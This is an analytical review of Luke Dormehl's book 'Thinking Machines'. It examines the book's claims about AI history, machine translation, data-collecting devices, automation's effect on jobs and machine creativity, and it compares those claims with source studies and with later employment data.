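# Luke Dormehl's "Thinking Machines" on AI, jobs, creativity and everyday life

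## The book and its picture of AI in everyday devices

*Thinking Machines* is a popular history of artificial intelligence (AI), the attempt to make computers do things that take intelligence when people do them. Its author, Luke Dormehl, is a British technology journalist who has written for *Wired*, the *Guardian* and *Fast Company*. His earlier books include *The Formula*, about algorithms and the problems they solve and create. WH Allen published the book in Britain in 2016 with the subtitle "The inside story of Artificial Intelligence and our race to build the future". TarcherPerigee published the American edition in March 2017 with the subtitle "The Quest for Artificial Intelligence – and Where It's Taking Us Next".

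Dormehl told Simon Cocking of *Irish Tech News* that he designed the book as a "jumping on" point for casual readers. He stopped adding material early in 2016, just late enough to mention the death of Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. The date matters when judging the book because ChatGPT came out more than six years later.

The first two chapters of Dormehl's book, "Whatever happened to good old-fashioned AI?" and "Another way to build AI", are history. The next two, "Intelligence is all around us" and "How may I serve you?", cover the AI that people already live with. Then come "How AI put our jobs in jeopardy" and "Can AI be creative?". The last two chapters concern the most distant future: "In the future there will be mindclones", on digital copies of people's minds, and "The future (risks) of thinking machines". A short conclusion, titled "Rise of the robots", follows.

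### Rules and learning

The history chapters centre on a disagreement about how to make a machine intelligent. In the early approach, which Dormehl calls Good Old-Fashioned AI, people write out the rules and facts that a program reasons with. Such a chess program contains the rules of the game, a formula for scoring positions and a procedure for searching through possible moves. The method suits tasks that people can spell out, but nobody can spell out how they recognise a face. The Kirkus review of Dormehl's book points out that computers played brilliant chess but could not recognise faces, which every two-month-old baby does.

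A neural network is a program of many simple connected units, each of which adds up the signals reaching it and passes on a result. To teach a network to recognise faces, programmers feed it many labelled pictures instead of writing rules, and after each wrong answer a procedure slightly adjusts the strength of the connections to reduce the error. Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University pioneered an early such network, the perceptron. The inventor Ray Kurzweil visited Rosenblatt in 1962, at the age of 14, and recalls in a review of Dormehl that Rosenblatt already thought the answer was to stack perceptrons in layers. In 1969 Minsky and a colleague, Seymour Papert, proved that perceptrons could not tell a connected figure from a disconnected one. Their theorem covered only single layers, but by Kurzweil's account it wiped out funding for about two decades. Networks with many layers, a technique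 now called deep learning, eventually did much of what Rosenblatt had promised.

Rule-based systems require expert labour, and learning systems require data, usually a great deal of it and usually other people's. This need for data explains much of what Dormehl writes about phones and household gadgets.

### From the World's Fair to Google Translate

Dormehl opens with a scene from the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, then turns to the 1964 New York World's Fair, where IBM gave three demonstrations. One machine read a date in a visitor's handwriting and printed a news headline from that day, a puppet Sherlock Holmes solved a case by computer logic, and a computer translated Russian at the height of the Cold War. Dormehl argues that all three technologies are now common and available to almost anyone, yet people still insist that AI has not arrived. He calls AI "computer science's Neverland",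 meaning something that is always about to arrive.

The original exhibits were more modest than Dormehl makes them sound. Dag Spicer, a curator at the Computer History Museum, notes in *IBM and the 1964 World's Fair* (2014) that the handwriting machine could read only numerals, a much easier task than reading words. The Holmes show, a lesson in binary logic for the public, was one of several in which puppets explained data processing, according to IBM's own account, *The 1964-65 New York World's Fair*.

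Two IBM researchers, Bowers and Fisk (1965), described the translator in detail in *The World's Fair Machine Translator* while the fair was still on. An operator typed in technical Russian, which travelled by telephone line to a computer in Kingston, New York. The computer held about 150,000 entries, roughly 125,000 of them dictionary items and the rest instructions. It searched for the longest entry that matched the incoming text, then checked up to four words on either side for clues to grammar. Even the short Russian phrase for "with groups" required eighteen searches, because its first word can mean "with" or "from" depending on the ending of the noun after it. The program had to look up the preposition, read the noun's ending, and then go back to choose the right meaning.

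When the rules could not settle on one word, the machine printed both candidates and left the reader to choose. A sample page contains "is/are" and the less helpful "contents/allowance". Bowers and Fisk called the output "usable, but not perfect", which seems fair. IBM and Georgetown University had already demonstrated a Russian–English system in 1954, with just 250 words and six grammar rules. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954*, records that it raised public hopes of high-quality automatic translation in the near future.

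Google Translate, the modern successor in Dormehl's account, does the same job by a different method. Google started with rule-based software licensed from a company named Systran, and Xconomy's *Inside Google's Age of Augmented Humanity* (2011) dates the complete switch to Google's own statistical models to October 2007. The translator David Bellos describes those models for lay readers in *How Google Translate Works* (2011). The software searches millions of documents that exist in two languages, such as the records of the United Nations and the European Union, and picks the most likely match for the user's sentence. It relies on the accumulated work of human translators rather than a grammar book, and Bellos complains that Google's promotional video does not dwell on this.

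IBM correctly predicted what computers would do, but was largely wrong about how they would do it. The same is true of facial recognition, which Dormehl presents as a successor to the Holmes puppets. A modern face recogniser learns from examples and relies very little on chains of deduction. Dormehl partly concedes this when he writes that "our approach to computer logic has changed in some ways", and he soon warns against imagining a straight line of progress.

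To show how far machine translation has come since 1964, Dormehl writes that Google Translate covers 58 languages, "or 3,306 separate translation services in total". This total counts each direction separately. Each of the 58 languages can be translated into the other 57, and 58 × 57 = 3,306. By the same count, IBM's 1964 exhibit offered one service, Russian into English.

The arithmetic is right, but the count of 58 languages was about five years old when the book appeared. Xconomy reported it in January 2011. Bellos printed both 58 and 3,306 that September, along with the four languages Dormehl uses as examples, so the passage probably comes from that article. In February 2016 Google's Sveta Kelman announced 13 more languages in *From Amharic to Xhosa, introducing Translate in 13 new languages* (2016), which brought the total to 103 and the number of translation directions to 103 × 102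 = 10,506. Even before the announcement there were 90 languages and 8,010 directions. The error doesn't weaken Dormehl's argument, since the correct figure is about three times as large and would have supported it better.

"Separate" is the weaker word in his sentence. Hardly any text exists in both Icelandic and Farsi, so the software translated from one into English and from English into the other. According to Languages of the World's *On Google Translate, again* (2011), only a few pairs were translated directly. If every pair without English went through English, 114 one-way systems, 57 into English and 57 out of it, could supply all 3,306 services. Going through English also made translations less accurate. The same blog describes a children's song whose happy geese became gay ones in translation, presumably because the English word "gay" has both senses.

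Whether this means that AI has arrived depends on which kind of AI a person means. Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as translation or chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would handle the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do. Everything in Dormehl's comparison is Narrow AI. But he also quotes the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would duplicate the brain's problem-solving within a decade, which is much closer to AGI. Someone who used Google Translate every day in 2016 could still correctly say that AI in Simon's sense was not here yet. Dormehl has a better case against people who treat a skill as proof of intelligence until a computer acquires it. Booklist's review of his book mentions such sceptics, who dismiss chess computers and Apple's Siri as clever programming.

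### What the devices collect and what comes back

Narrow AI reached most people through things they already owned or were about to buy. getAbstract's summary of *Thinking Machines* lists wearable devices, smartphones, smart homes and digital assistants among the places it is found. Most of these are either smart assistants or part of the internet of things. A smart assistant is software, such as Siri, that carries out spoken or written requests. The internet of things consists of everyday objects with sensors and network connections.

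The American publisher's description of Dormehl's book mentions refrigerators that tell their owners when the milk will expire. The refrigerator has to register when milk goes in so that software can infer when it will spoil. In exchange for the warning, a company may hold a running list of what the household eats and drinks. Although information about milk is trivial, a year of such lists could show who is on a diet, who has stopped buying alcohol and when the family goes away.

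Shonette Laffy picks out five cases from the book in her *Book review* for the human-resources site HRZone. The table shows the exchange in each.

| Product | What it collects | What the software infers | What the user gets | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siri, on Apple phones | Spoken requests, location | The words, and the service the user wants | A weather forecast, for instance | A history of questions and places |
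| Amazon Echo, a speaker for the home | Speech in the room after a trigger word | The request and, over time, the household's habits | News, music, control of lights | A record of domestic routine |
| Amy, a scheduling assistant | Emails about a meeting, calendar entries | When everyone is free | A meeting in the diary | Access to correspondence, including other people's |
| Clippy, the paperclip in Microsoft Word | Typing and menu choices | The kind of document under way | Tips, mostly unwanted | Attention |
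| Fitbit, at a discount from an employer | Movement and other body signals | Steps, exercise, sleep | Feedback on fitness and a cheaper device | A health record that interests employers and insurers |

Clippy is the oldest of the five, and Laffy wonders whether it is the worst character in the history of software. It also collected the least information about its users, almost none, so it offered a novice much the same help as an expert writing a thousandth letter. To avoid this mistake, an assistant has to remember things about its user, which also makes it intrusive. Cocking, in a separate review of the book, describes phone assistants as edging towards "creepily all knowing".

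In a talk at the design agency AKQA, Dormehl said that AI was hard to separate from the arrival of big data. AKQA's summary, *The creation of Thinking Machines*, reports his view that such data would make virtual assistants more and more personalised. This fits the book's first chapter, where he describes how recommendation systems use the data people generate to constantly forecast which stories, books or songs they will like. Better forecasts attract more use, which produces more data.

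This works well for predicting a song, but it was less clear that it would work for conversation, because the assistants of the time were only partly learning systems. *Scientific American*'s *Move Over, Siri* described their replies as lines that writers and programmers had scripted in advance, and their software as "a passel of if/then statements". Apple employed comedy writers for Siri's jokes. Hand-written scripts and rules like these are a form of Good Old-Fashioned AI. More data about the user could help such an assistant guess which script to run, but not produce an answer that nobody had written. Three of Siri's creators had left Apple to found Viv Labs and build a more capable successor.

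Control of the device also affects which companies can offer personalisation. The programmer Noah Kantrowitz points out that a personal assistant is valuable because it is always close at hand and has access to everything, and that the makers of phone and computer operating systems had no interest in giving rivals the same access. Other companies turned to offices instead, which is why X.ai sold Amy as a substitute for a secretary. If Dormehl was right about data, the firms that controlled the devices would collect the most and extend their lead.

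The Fitbit case differs from the others because an employer is involved. Laffy reports that BP and several other companies offer staff subsidised trackers to lower insurance premiums. Employees who turn down a tracker may lose money, so they are less free to refuse than someone who finds Siri unsettling and would lose only a convenience by switching it off. Laffy does not say whether managers or insurers see individual records or only totals for the workforce. If they see only totals, the scheme is a fairly ordinary wellness perk. Individual records would let the people who set an employee's pay and premiums see data from that employee's tracker.

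Ten years later, Google Translate has become something close to an assistant. Google moved it to neural networks in 2016, the year of Dormehl's British edition, and now also runs it on Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. The service covers almost 250 languages and more than 60,000 possible pairs, and has over a billion users a month, according to Rose Yao's *Celebrating 20 years of Google Translate* (2026). It can interpret a live conversation through ordinary headphones while keeping the speaker's tone, and it can correct a learner's pronunciation. Some of the personalisation that Dormehl foresaw works more simply than he suggested, because learners just tell the app their goals. More than a third of Google's live translation sessions now last over five minutes, whereas the scripted exchanges of 2016 seldom went far beyond a question and an answer.

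## Automation and jobs: why Dormehl was optimistic

Dormehl called his chapter on work "How AI put our jobs in jeopardy", but its conclusion is optimistic. "Barring some catastrophic risk", he writes, AI will be "an overall net positive for humanity when it comes to employment". Kurzweil quotes the line with approval in a review, *How we'll end up merging with our technology* (2017). The claim excludes catastrophes, and even with a "net" positive, millions of people could do worse while total employment rises.

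Booklist's reviewer took from the chapter a warning that AI may soon displace half the workers in technologically advanced countries, while Laffy found the book far more hopeful than most writing on AI and jobs. In 2016, soon after the British edition came out, Dormehl wrote an article for HRZone called *A reason to be optimistic about future jobs*. It includes both views, opening with an alarming number and then giving reasons not to worry.

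### Where the 47% came from

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), the Oxford researchers Frey and Osborne judged 47% of American jobs susceptible to automation. They called these jobs "potentially automatable over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". Dormehl is much more definite. He gives a deadline of two decades, and within a sentence he moves from calling the jobs "susceptible" to saying that people will no longer do them. By the time of his talk at AKQA, he had shortened the deadline to ten years.

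Frey and Osborne started from a US Labor Department database that describes what each occupation involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 occupations they felt sure about and marked each one 1 if the best equipment of the day, given enough data, could do every task in the job, and 0 if it could not. They then took nine scores from the database for things machines did badly. Three were physical (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two were creative (originality and fine arts), and four were social (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They fitted a statistical model to the relationship between these scores and the 70 marks, then used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations.

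All jobs in an occupation counted as high-risk if its probability of automation was above 0.7, and none did otherwise. The high-risk occupations held 47% of the 138 million jobs in the data, or about 65 million.

Frey and Osborne tested the program by training it on half of the 70 occupations and using it to classify the rest, and they repeated this test a hundred times. It scored almost 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is a good result, but it shows only that the program could reproduce the researchers' opinions. Nobody could check whether those opinions were right, because most of the automation had not happened yet. The estimate also leaves out whether a machine would be cheaper than a worker.

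Dormehl's main complaint is that the figure is based on the assumption that work in 2036 will be the same as in 2016. He is right, but Frey and Osborne had already said so. They looked only at the mix of jobs that existed in 2010 and did not try to forecast which new ones would appear.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, found a more serious problem. Frey and Osborne had treated everyone in an occupation as if they did the same tasks. Arntz and colleagues matched Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities to an international survey in which workers reported their own tasks. They estimated how the tasks related to the probabilities, then calculated a new probability for each worker. Only 9% of American workers had a probability of 70% or higher.

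Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% chance of automation, but only 24% of them do their jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. The estimate for retail salespeople was 92%, but only 4% of them work with neither.

The 9% figure can also be misleading. Counting individual tasks moves many workers from the extremes towards the middle, but the cut-off stays at 70%. A clerk whose figure drops from 98% to 65% is no longer counted, though much of the clerk's work may still be easy to automate. Arntz and colleagues also did not treat their 9% as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch tasks, and new technology creates demand for other work. They did expect low-qualified workers to bear most of the burden of adjustment. Their paper came out a few months before Dormehl's article and would have given him a better argument than several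 of those he used.

### New occupations and human helpers

Dormehl first replies that technology creates jobs as well as destroying them. He counts more than 1,500 new official occupations since 1990, including software engineers, database administrators, search-engine specialists and "Snapchat influencers". But a job title may cover a million people or a few hundred, so this count doesn't show how many jobs were created. To replace all 65 million jobs in the Oxford high-risk group, 1,500 occupations would need to employ an average of about 43,000 people each. Some of the titles also describe older work, since people were engineering software and administering databases well before 1990.

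A second source of jobs is the AI itself. Dormehl describes "Artificial Artificial Intelligence", meaning paid human help for automated systems. Twitter, for instance, employed contract workers called judges to interpret suddenly popular search terms. He concedes that much of this work pays badly because many people around the world can do it. He expects pay to rise as the systems improve and need more specialised help.

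That may be true for the specialists, but it does little for the original judges, whose answers could help the software work without them. Dormehl doubts that everyone will become a Twitter judge, and he admits that such work had not yet replaced many ordinary jobs.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

Dormehl's strongest evidence comes from the economist David Autor, who asks in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) why two centuries of labour-saving machinery have not abolished work. Most jobs combine several kinds of task, and when a machine makes some of them cheaper, the others usually become more valuable. The cash machine took over much of what bank tellers did, yet the United States ended up with more tellers, who spent less time counting money and more time selling loans and credit cards.

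Dormehl misdates the growth in bank teller jobs. He writes that between 1995 and 2010 the number of cash machines rose from 100,000 to 400,000 and teller employment grew by 50,000. Autor gives those years only for the machines. His teller figures, which rise from 500,000 to about 550,000, cover 1980 to 2010. That is 10% in thirty years, or roughly 0.3% a year, slower than the growth of the labour force. Dormehl's version doubles that pace. It also implies that banks were adding tellers while the number of machines quadrupled, which Autor's figures do not establish.

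Autor, drawing on the economist James Bessen, explains that cash machines made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Creators' *What Bank ATMs Teach Us About AI*, an opinion column from August 2026, repeats Bessen's numbers. The average urban branch went from about 20 tellers to about 13, and the number of urban branches grew by 43%.

If a city starts with 100 branches and 20 tellers in each, it has 2,000 tellers. With 143 branches and 13 tellers in each, it has 1,859, a fall of 7%. The new branches replace about four-fifths of the jobs lost at the original ones, but banks would have needed 54% more branches to keep the number of tellers level. On these numbers, the new branches explain why tellers did not disappear, but not why their number grew. Part of the explanation may be the periods and places covered, since Autor's branch figures are for cities between 1988 and 2004.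 Autor also notes that deregulation, which had nothing to do with machines, was allowing banks to open more branches at the time.

Teller employment has fallen since 2010, which weakens Dormehl's example. An archived edition of *Tellers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile, lists 560,000 jobs in 2010. The bureau expected 1% growth by 2020, although it already thought online and mobile banking would reduce demand. Instead, the number fell to 502,700 in 2016, according to official figures on the careers site CareerPlanner, so teller jobs were already declining when Dormehl cited them as a reason for optimism. By 2025 there were 339,200 jobs, 39% fewer than in 2010, and the bureau projects 294,500 in 2035.

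Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, blames mobile banking for the loss of teller jobs. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, whereas phone apps gave customers little reason to visit them. Bank branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%. Oks counts only full-time tellers, so the totals are lower than the bureau's, but they fell by half between 2010 and 2022. Oks probably gives the iPhone a little too much credit, since some of the steepest losses came during the pandemic. Still, the distinction is useful, because workers often keep their jobs when a business automates tasks but become vulnerable when customers no longer need the business to work that way.

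Autor had warned against treating the tellers as typical. He wrote that a construction worker who is good with a shovel but cannot drive an excavator will generally earn less as excavators spread, and that a teller who could count cash but not sell was "unlikely to fare well at a modern bank". Dormehl's article omits these warnings.

### Routine, bespoke and undesirable work

Dormehl generalises from the tellers that people should hand codified work to machines and concentrate on what machines do badly. Citing the economist William Nordhaus, he says the cost of codified work has fallen by "between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion" since the digital age began. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gives that range as the factor by which computer performance has improved since people calculated by hand. The baseline is someone who takes seven seconds to add two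 five-digit numbers, so the comparison starts well before the digital age. Autor, using the same paper, says the cost of a standard set of computations fell at least 1.7 trillion-fold, mostly since 1980. Dormehl is right that firms had a huge incentive to computerise, but cheaper computation reduces the cost of a job only after somebody has found a way to turn that job into computation.

To describe the work that remains for people, Dormehl uses the legal writer Richard Susskind's distinction between standard legal work and "bespoke" work done for one client. Companies such as LegalZoom can use software to produce routine contracts. Lawyers still handle the arguments and strategy, perhaps with an AI system to help them tailor a case to a particular judge.

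Dormehl's advice is reasonable for a lawyer, but a law firm could follow it exactly and still employ fewer people. Autor points out that information technology makes professionals more productive and also replaces many of the people who support them, including paralegals, secretaries and research assistants.

The split also holds only if computers remain limited to codified work, and Dormehl's own history chapters suggest they won't. Autor calls this limit Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's observation that people know more than they can tell. Neural networks overcome much of it by learning from examples. Frey and Osborne therefore argued in 2013 that machines could already do almost any task, given enough data, except certain kinds of physical, creative and social work. Dormehl lists similar human strengths, mainly creativity and relationships, and disagrees with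 them mostly about how many jobs those strengths can support.

According to Laffy, the book also replies that many of the losses will fall on "undesirable work" such as manufacturing. Such work can damage people's health and exploit workers in poorer countries, so automation might bring a shift to more ethical employment. But losing a bad job helps workers only if they can find a better one. Factory jobs are also only part of the 47%. Frey and Osborne expected the first wave to include office staff and drivers, many of whom would rather keep their jobs.

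According to Laffy, the book also looks forward to more creative jobs and a better balance between work and the rest of life. The *Financial Times* reporter Sarah O'Connor used to hold a similar view. *What are we building?* (Flanagan, 2026) recounts that she trusted technology to remove dangerous, dirty and boring work, and has written a book about why she changed her mind. In an interview for Engelsberg Ideas' *The real risk of AI*, O'Connor describes translators whose work now feels faster but more mechanical, like a production line. Their experience shows that automation does not always remove the dull work, though a few conversations cannot show what happens to most workers.

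Dormehl's one argument that does not depend on what machines can do is that people care about who is doing the job. When IBM's Watson computer beat the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, he says, it was still "the human personalities we want to see". This is true of quiz contestants, and probably of nurses and teachers, but very few people choose an accountant for their personality.

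### Wages and the transition

Kurzweil supports Dormehl's conclusion with a century of American history. In 1900, about 40% of workers worked on farms and over 20% in factories. By 2015, those shares had fallen to 2% and 8.7%, but the workforce had grown from 24 million to 142 million, and average hourly pay was eleven times higher after adjusting for inflation. Kurzweil concludes that for every job eliminated, people invented several new ones.

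Much of that growth came from having more people. Kurzweil's figures imply a population of about 77 million in 1900 and 323 million in 2015. If the share of people working had stayed at its 1900 level of 31%, the workforce would have reached 100 million. The other 42 million came from a rise in that share to 44%, and Autor notes that women were moving from the home into paid work during the century. The figures are still good evidence against the idea that automation must cause mass unemployment, but we can learn very little from them about how individual farmhands fared.

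The blogger at Doubt the Experts found the jobs chapter the least satisfactory in the book and called it "rather naïve". The blogger says Dormehl imagines people either writing code or selling handmade goods online, ignores how AI drives down costs and removes traditional careers, and never explains how society would get from the old jobs to the new ones. The blogger expects most people to end up in a "gig" economy with lower incomes and little security unless there are large structural changes.

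Dormehl's article answers some of this. Tellers and lawyers are neither coders nor artisans, and the teller case at least suggests how lower costs can create work. He also admits that helping AI systems often pays badly. He offers almost nothing on security or the transition. He tells readers not to expect to retire from the job they have now, but doesn't say who will pay for their retraining or what they will live on in the meantime. He observes that people in 2016 lived better and worked fewer hours than their predecessors, but this describes the average, and the blogger's complaint is about people who are worse off than that.

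Autor's data give some support to the blogger's prediction that most people are heading for lower incomes, though they don't prove it. Four groups of middle-skill occupations (sales, office work, production and machine operation) made up 60% of American employment in 1979 and 46% in 2012. Jobs grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale instead, and after 2000 wages fell in many of the low-paid service jobs that were expanding. The number of jobs can therefore grow without a matching growth in good jobs.

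A US presidential commission in the 1960s was optimistic about automation but took the transition seriously. It concluded, in words Autor quotes, that "technology eliminates jobs, not work", and it recommended a guaranteed minimum income, two years of free college or vocational education, and government jobs for people who could not find other work. Dormehl's article is similarly optimistic but recommends none of these measures.

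### Jobs and machines in 2026

AI can now do far more of the work that Dormehl thought people would keep. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Freelance projects are usually made to one client's order, so being "bespoke", in Susskind's term, protects work much less than it did in 2016, at least if the work can be delivered as a computer file. But a project is only part of a job, because somebody still has to find the client, work out what the client wants and take responsibility if the project goes wrong.

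Employment has changed much less. The Oxford study's "decade or two" runs until 2033, so its 47% figure, if it was a prediction, has not yet failed. The ten-year version from Dormehl's talk has nearly run out, and nowhere near half of all occupations have disappeared. Frey and Osborne put cashiers in the high-risk group, yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Cashiers* counts 3,157,200 of them in 2024 and projects a 10% fall over the following decade. The bureau projects 3% growth across all occupations between 2025 and 2035, though that forecast could prove wrong if AI spreads unexpectedly fast.

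One reason for the gap is that only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that *Fortune* reported in December 2026 in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, though the share is over 60% in computing and publishing. The Irish Times' *Yes, AI could steal your job* (2026) gives other reasons. Insurers are nervous about covering fully autonomous radiology systems, because a faulty one could make mistakes far faster than any doctor. Some local journalists in Cleveland have heard that AI will write their stories, while the columnist's employer has promised to keep using people. Both newsrooms may have access to much the same software, but their managers and customers differ.

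The clearest warning concerns workers at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied American payroll records and found a 13% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose. They controlled for shocks to individual firms, but a study of this kind cannot completely rule out other causes, such as a slump in hiring after the technology boom. If AI is responsible, Dormehl's advice to move from routine tasks to bespoke ones will mainly help people who already have a job, because beginners have usually learned a profession by doing its routine work.

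## Whether machines can be creative

The creativity chapter in Dormehl's book follows the one on jobs, which includes creative work among the refuges from automation. The blogger at Doubt the Experts, who disliked the jobs chapter, found this one the most interesting. *Is the rule of the robots coming?*, The Irish Catholic's review of the British edition, summarizes the chapter's argument that software with enough music or images to work from learns their patterns and uses them to produce more. The reviewer sums this up as machines finding new ways to combine old ideas. Dormehl includes a sample of machine fiction, a short account of a bank heist, which the reviewer thought was no rival to *War and Peace* but good enough to work as a story.

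Some people in the field think creativity requires only recombination. The composer and AI researcher David Cope, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Rise of the Robot Artist*, defines creativity as linking two things that don't seem logically connected and producing something people value. He says this is easy for machines.

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden offers a more demanding test, which requires a creative idea to be new, surprising and valuable. People arrive at such ideas in three ways. They can combine familiar ideas, as cartoonists did when they drew the London mayor Ken Livingstone as a newt. They can explore an existing style, as a poet does by writing another limerick. Or they can transform the style by changing its rules to allow something that was impossible under the old ones.

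Boden agrees with Cope that a computer can combine ideas endlessly, but most combinations are pointless. The newt cartoon worked because Livingstone was known for liking newts, and a program would need a vast store of such knowledge to see the joke. So recombination can be enough for creativity, provided that someone or something can tell the good combinations from the rest. The drawing program AARON still relied on its creator, Harold Cohen, for this. It produced 150 pictures a night, and he looked through them all and picked five to print.

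### The Beatles albums

According to The Irish Catholic, Dormehl interviewed an academic who loaded all the Beatles' music into a computer in no particular order, and the computer put the releases in the right order. The academic is almost certainly Lior Shamir of Lawrence Technological University in Michigan, who published such a study with a graduate student, Joe George, in 2014. They had adapted the method from earlier work on whale calls.

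Lawrence Technological University's *Artificial intelligence identifies the musical progression of the Beatles* (2014) describes how George and Shamir turned 11 songs from each of the band's 13 British studio albums into spectrograms. A spectrogram is a picture of sound that shows time horizontally, frequency vertically, and volume as brightness. Software reduced each picture to almost 3,000 numbers describing its textures, shapes and other visual features. The program then compared every pair of songs and used the results to calculate how similar the albums were.

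*Please Please Me* came out closest to the second album, *With the Beatles*, and furthest from *Abbey Road*. The program also placed *Let It Be* before *Abbey Road*, although the band released it afterwards. It therefore recovered the order of recording, which is more impressive than recovering the order of release. Luck is an implausible explanation, because 13 albums can be lined up in more than three billion ways, even if a line and its reverse count as one. But similarity has no direction, so a person still has to say which end of the line came first.

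It is less clear what the program detected. A spectrogram reflects the microphones and mixing as well as the music, so some of the "progression" may come from changes in recording rather than in the songs. *Come Together* (2026), a statistical analysis of the band's music, uses only the first seven albums because experimental production considerably changed the sound of the later ones. It also analyzes 137 features of harmony and melody instead of raw audio.

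The method had mixed success elsewhere. Shamir reports in HuffPost's *From Whale Songs to the Beatles* that the program put Queen's albums in almost perfect order, but produced nothing sensible for Led Zeppelin and lumped Taylor Swift's albums together. George and Shamir, in *Computer-based approaches to music research*, tried a similar method on genres. It recognised all 70 classical pieces but only 16 of 70 alternative tracks, and labelled 34 of the others rock.

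People supplied the recordings, the grouping into albums and the list of things to measure, and the computer made the comparisons. The program composed nothing, and Shamir describes it as a critic. The Irish Catholic adds that the machine can predict what a Beatles album from 2026 might sound like, but Shamir's articles describe only the sorting of existing albums. Extending a trend in 3,000 measurements would give another list of measurements, which many different sounds could fit.

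No such album has appeared as of 2026. AI did contribute to a Beatles release in 2023, but only by separating John Lennon's voice from an old recording so that the surviving members could finish the song, according to Bauder (2023) in *Paul McCartney, Ringo Starr and Peter Jackson used AI*.

### NASA's evolved antenna

Library Journal's review of Dormehl emphasises a different technique, the evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. The reviewer says this is how a computer comes up with original ideas and surprising solutions. The best-known example is an antenna for Space Technology 5, a NASA mission that launched three small satellites in March 2006.

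Linden, Hornby and colleagues describe how they evolved the antenna. They first chose the general type, a wire antenna with four identical arms. The computer worked on a population of designs for a single arm, each written as instructions to add a wire of a certain length or turn by a certain angle. For each design, software built the arm in simulation, copied it three times to complete the antenna, and calculated how well the result would send and receive. The computer then produced the next generation from variations of the better designs and repeated the cycle.

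The engineers also wrote the scoring rule, and they put a great deal of human judgement about antennas into its few lines. Lower scores were better. In a later version of the rule, the target for signal strength at most angles was 2 decibels. A design that reached the target had no penalty, and one at 1 decibel had a penalty of 1. Every decibel below zero counted triple, so a design at −1 had a penalty of 2 + 3 = 5. The program then multiplied each penalty by a weight for how much that angle mattered.

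During tests of the first evolved antenna, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit. The satellites now needed a signal straight overhead, where any symmetrical four-arm design has a dead spot. More evolution could not have helped, because every design in the population had four arms. The engineers switched to a single arm, revised the scoring and had a new antenna in less than a month. Boden credits some evolutionary programs with transforming their own rules, but this one only explored designs within rules that the engineers had to transform.

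The evolutionary search still worked very well. On a mock-up of the satellite, two evolved antennas achieved 93% efficiency, while two of a contractor's conventional design achieved 38%. The evolved design also took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the conventional one.

Strategic Finance's *Getting Smarter* suggests that the antenna passes the Lovelace Test, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Ada Lovelace. A machine passes if it can repeatedly produce something original and its human creator cannot explain how. Jason Lohn, one of the NASA engineers, reportedly could not say why the bent-paperclip shape worked so well. But the test is about how the machine arrived at its result, and Lohn's team explained that in detail. It is also an odd test of creativity, since a machine could fail simply because its makers had studied it more closely.

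The same article quotes a better argument from Dormehl's book, one that at least holds people and machines to the same standard. EVE, a "robot scientist" at the University of Manchester, forms hypotheses about possible drugs, then designs and runs experiments to test them. Its creator, Ross King, says people would certainly call this creative if a human did it.

### Watson's recipes

After Watson won *Jeopardy!*, IBM gave the Watson name to a system that invented recipes, and Mal Warwick on Books lists Watson "turning chef" among the surprising applications in Dormehl's book. In *A Big Data Approach to Computational Creativity*, Varshney, Pinel and colleagues (2013) explain how the system worked. They designed it to evaluate its own output, which AARON could not do.

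A cook first chooses a key ingredient, a regional style and a type of dish, such as soup or quiche. The software then generates thousands or millions of ingredient lists, partly by altering and recombining existing recipes. It ranks them by how surprising and pleasant they are and how well the ingredients pair. The cook makes the final choice, usually from the top ten.

The surprise score measures how much a new dish would change a person's view of existing dishes. If *p(M)* is the weight the person gives to a known dish *M*, and *p(M|A)* is the weight after encountering the new dish *A*, the score is the sum of *p(M|A)* × log[*p(M|A)/p(M)*] over all the known dishes. For someone who knows only two dishes and weights them equally, a new dish that doesn't change the weights scores zero, and one that shifts them to 90% and 10% scores about 0.53 bits.

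Pleasantness was harder to predict. The researchers took human ratings of 70 smells and fitted a model that predicts a compound's rating from chemical properties such as molecular complexity. They then assumed that the pleasantness of a mixture is roughly a weighted sum of the pleasantness of its parts. This implies that two ingredients that smell good apart should smell good together, which is not always true. The separate pairing score may help identify some clashes. Texture, temperature and sound also affect flavour, but the pleasantness score covers only smell.

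Varshney and colleagues report that judges rated some of the system's recipes, including a Caymanian plantain dessert, as more creative than existing ones online. They give no scores, so it is hard to know how much more creative the recipes were. Still, IBM's system comes closer to Boden's test than the other two examples. It generated the combinations and, unlike AARON, made an initial assessment of which were worth cooking. People supplied the old recipes, the smell ratings and the theory of what makes food good, and they made the final choice.

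### The Danish translator

All this software depends on other people's work, and The Irish Catholic reports one case from the book where this looks unfair. Google uses Hanna Luetzen's Danish translations of the Harry Potter novels to improve its English–Danish service and pays her nothing. Dormehl argues that if data is the oil of the digital economy, "we need to put a proper valuation on it".

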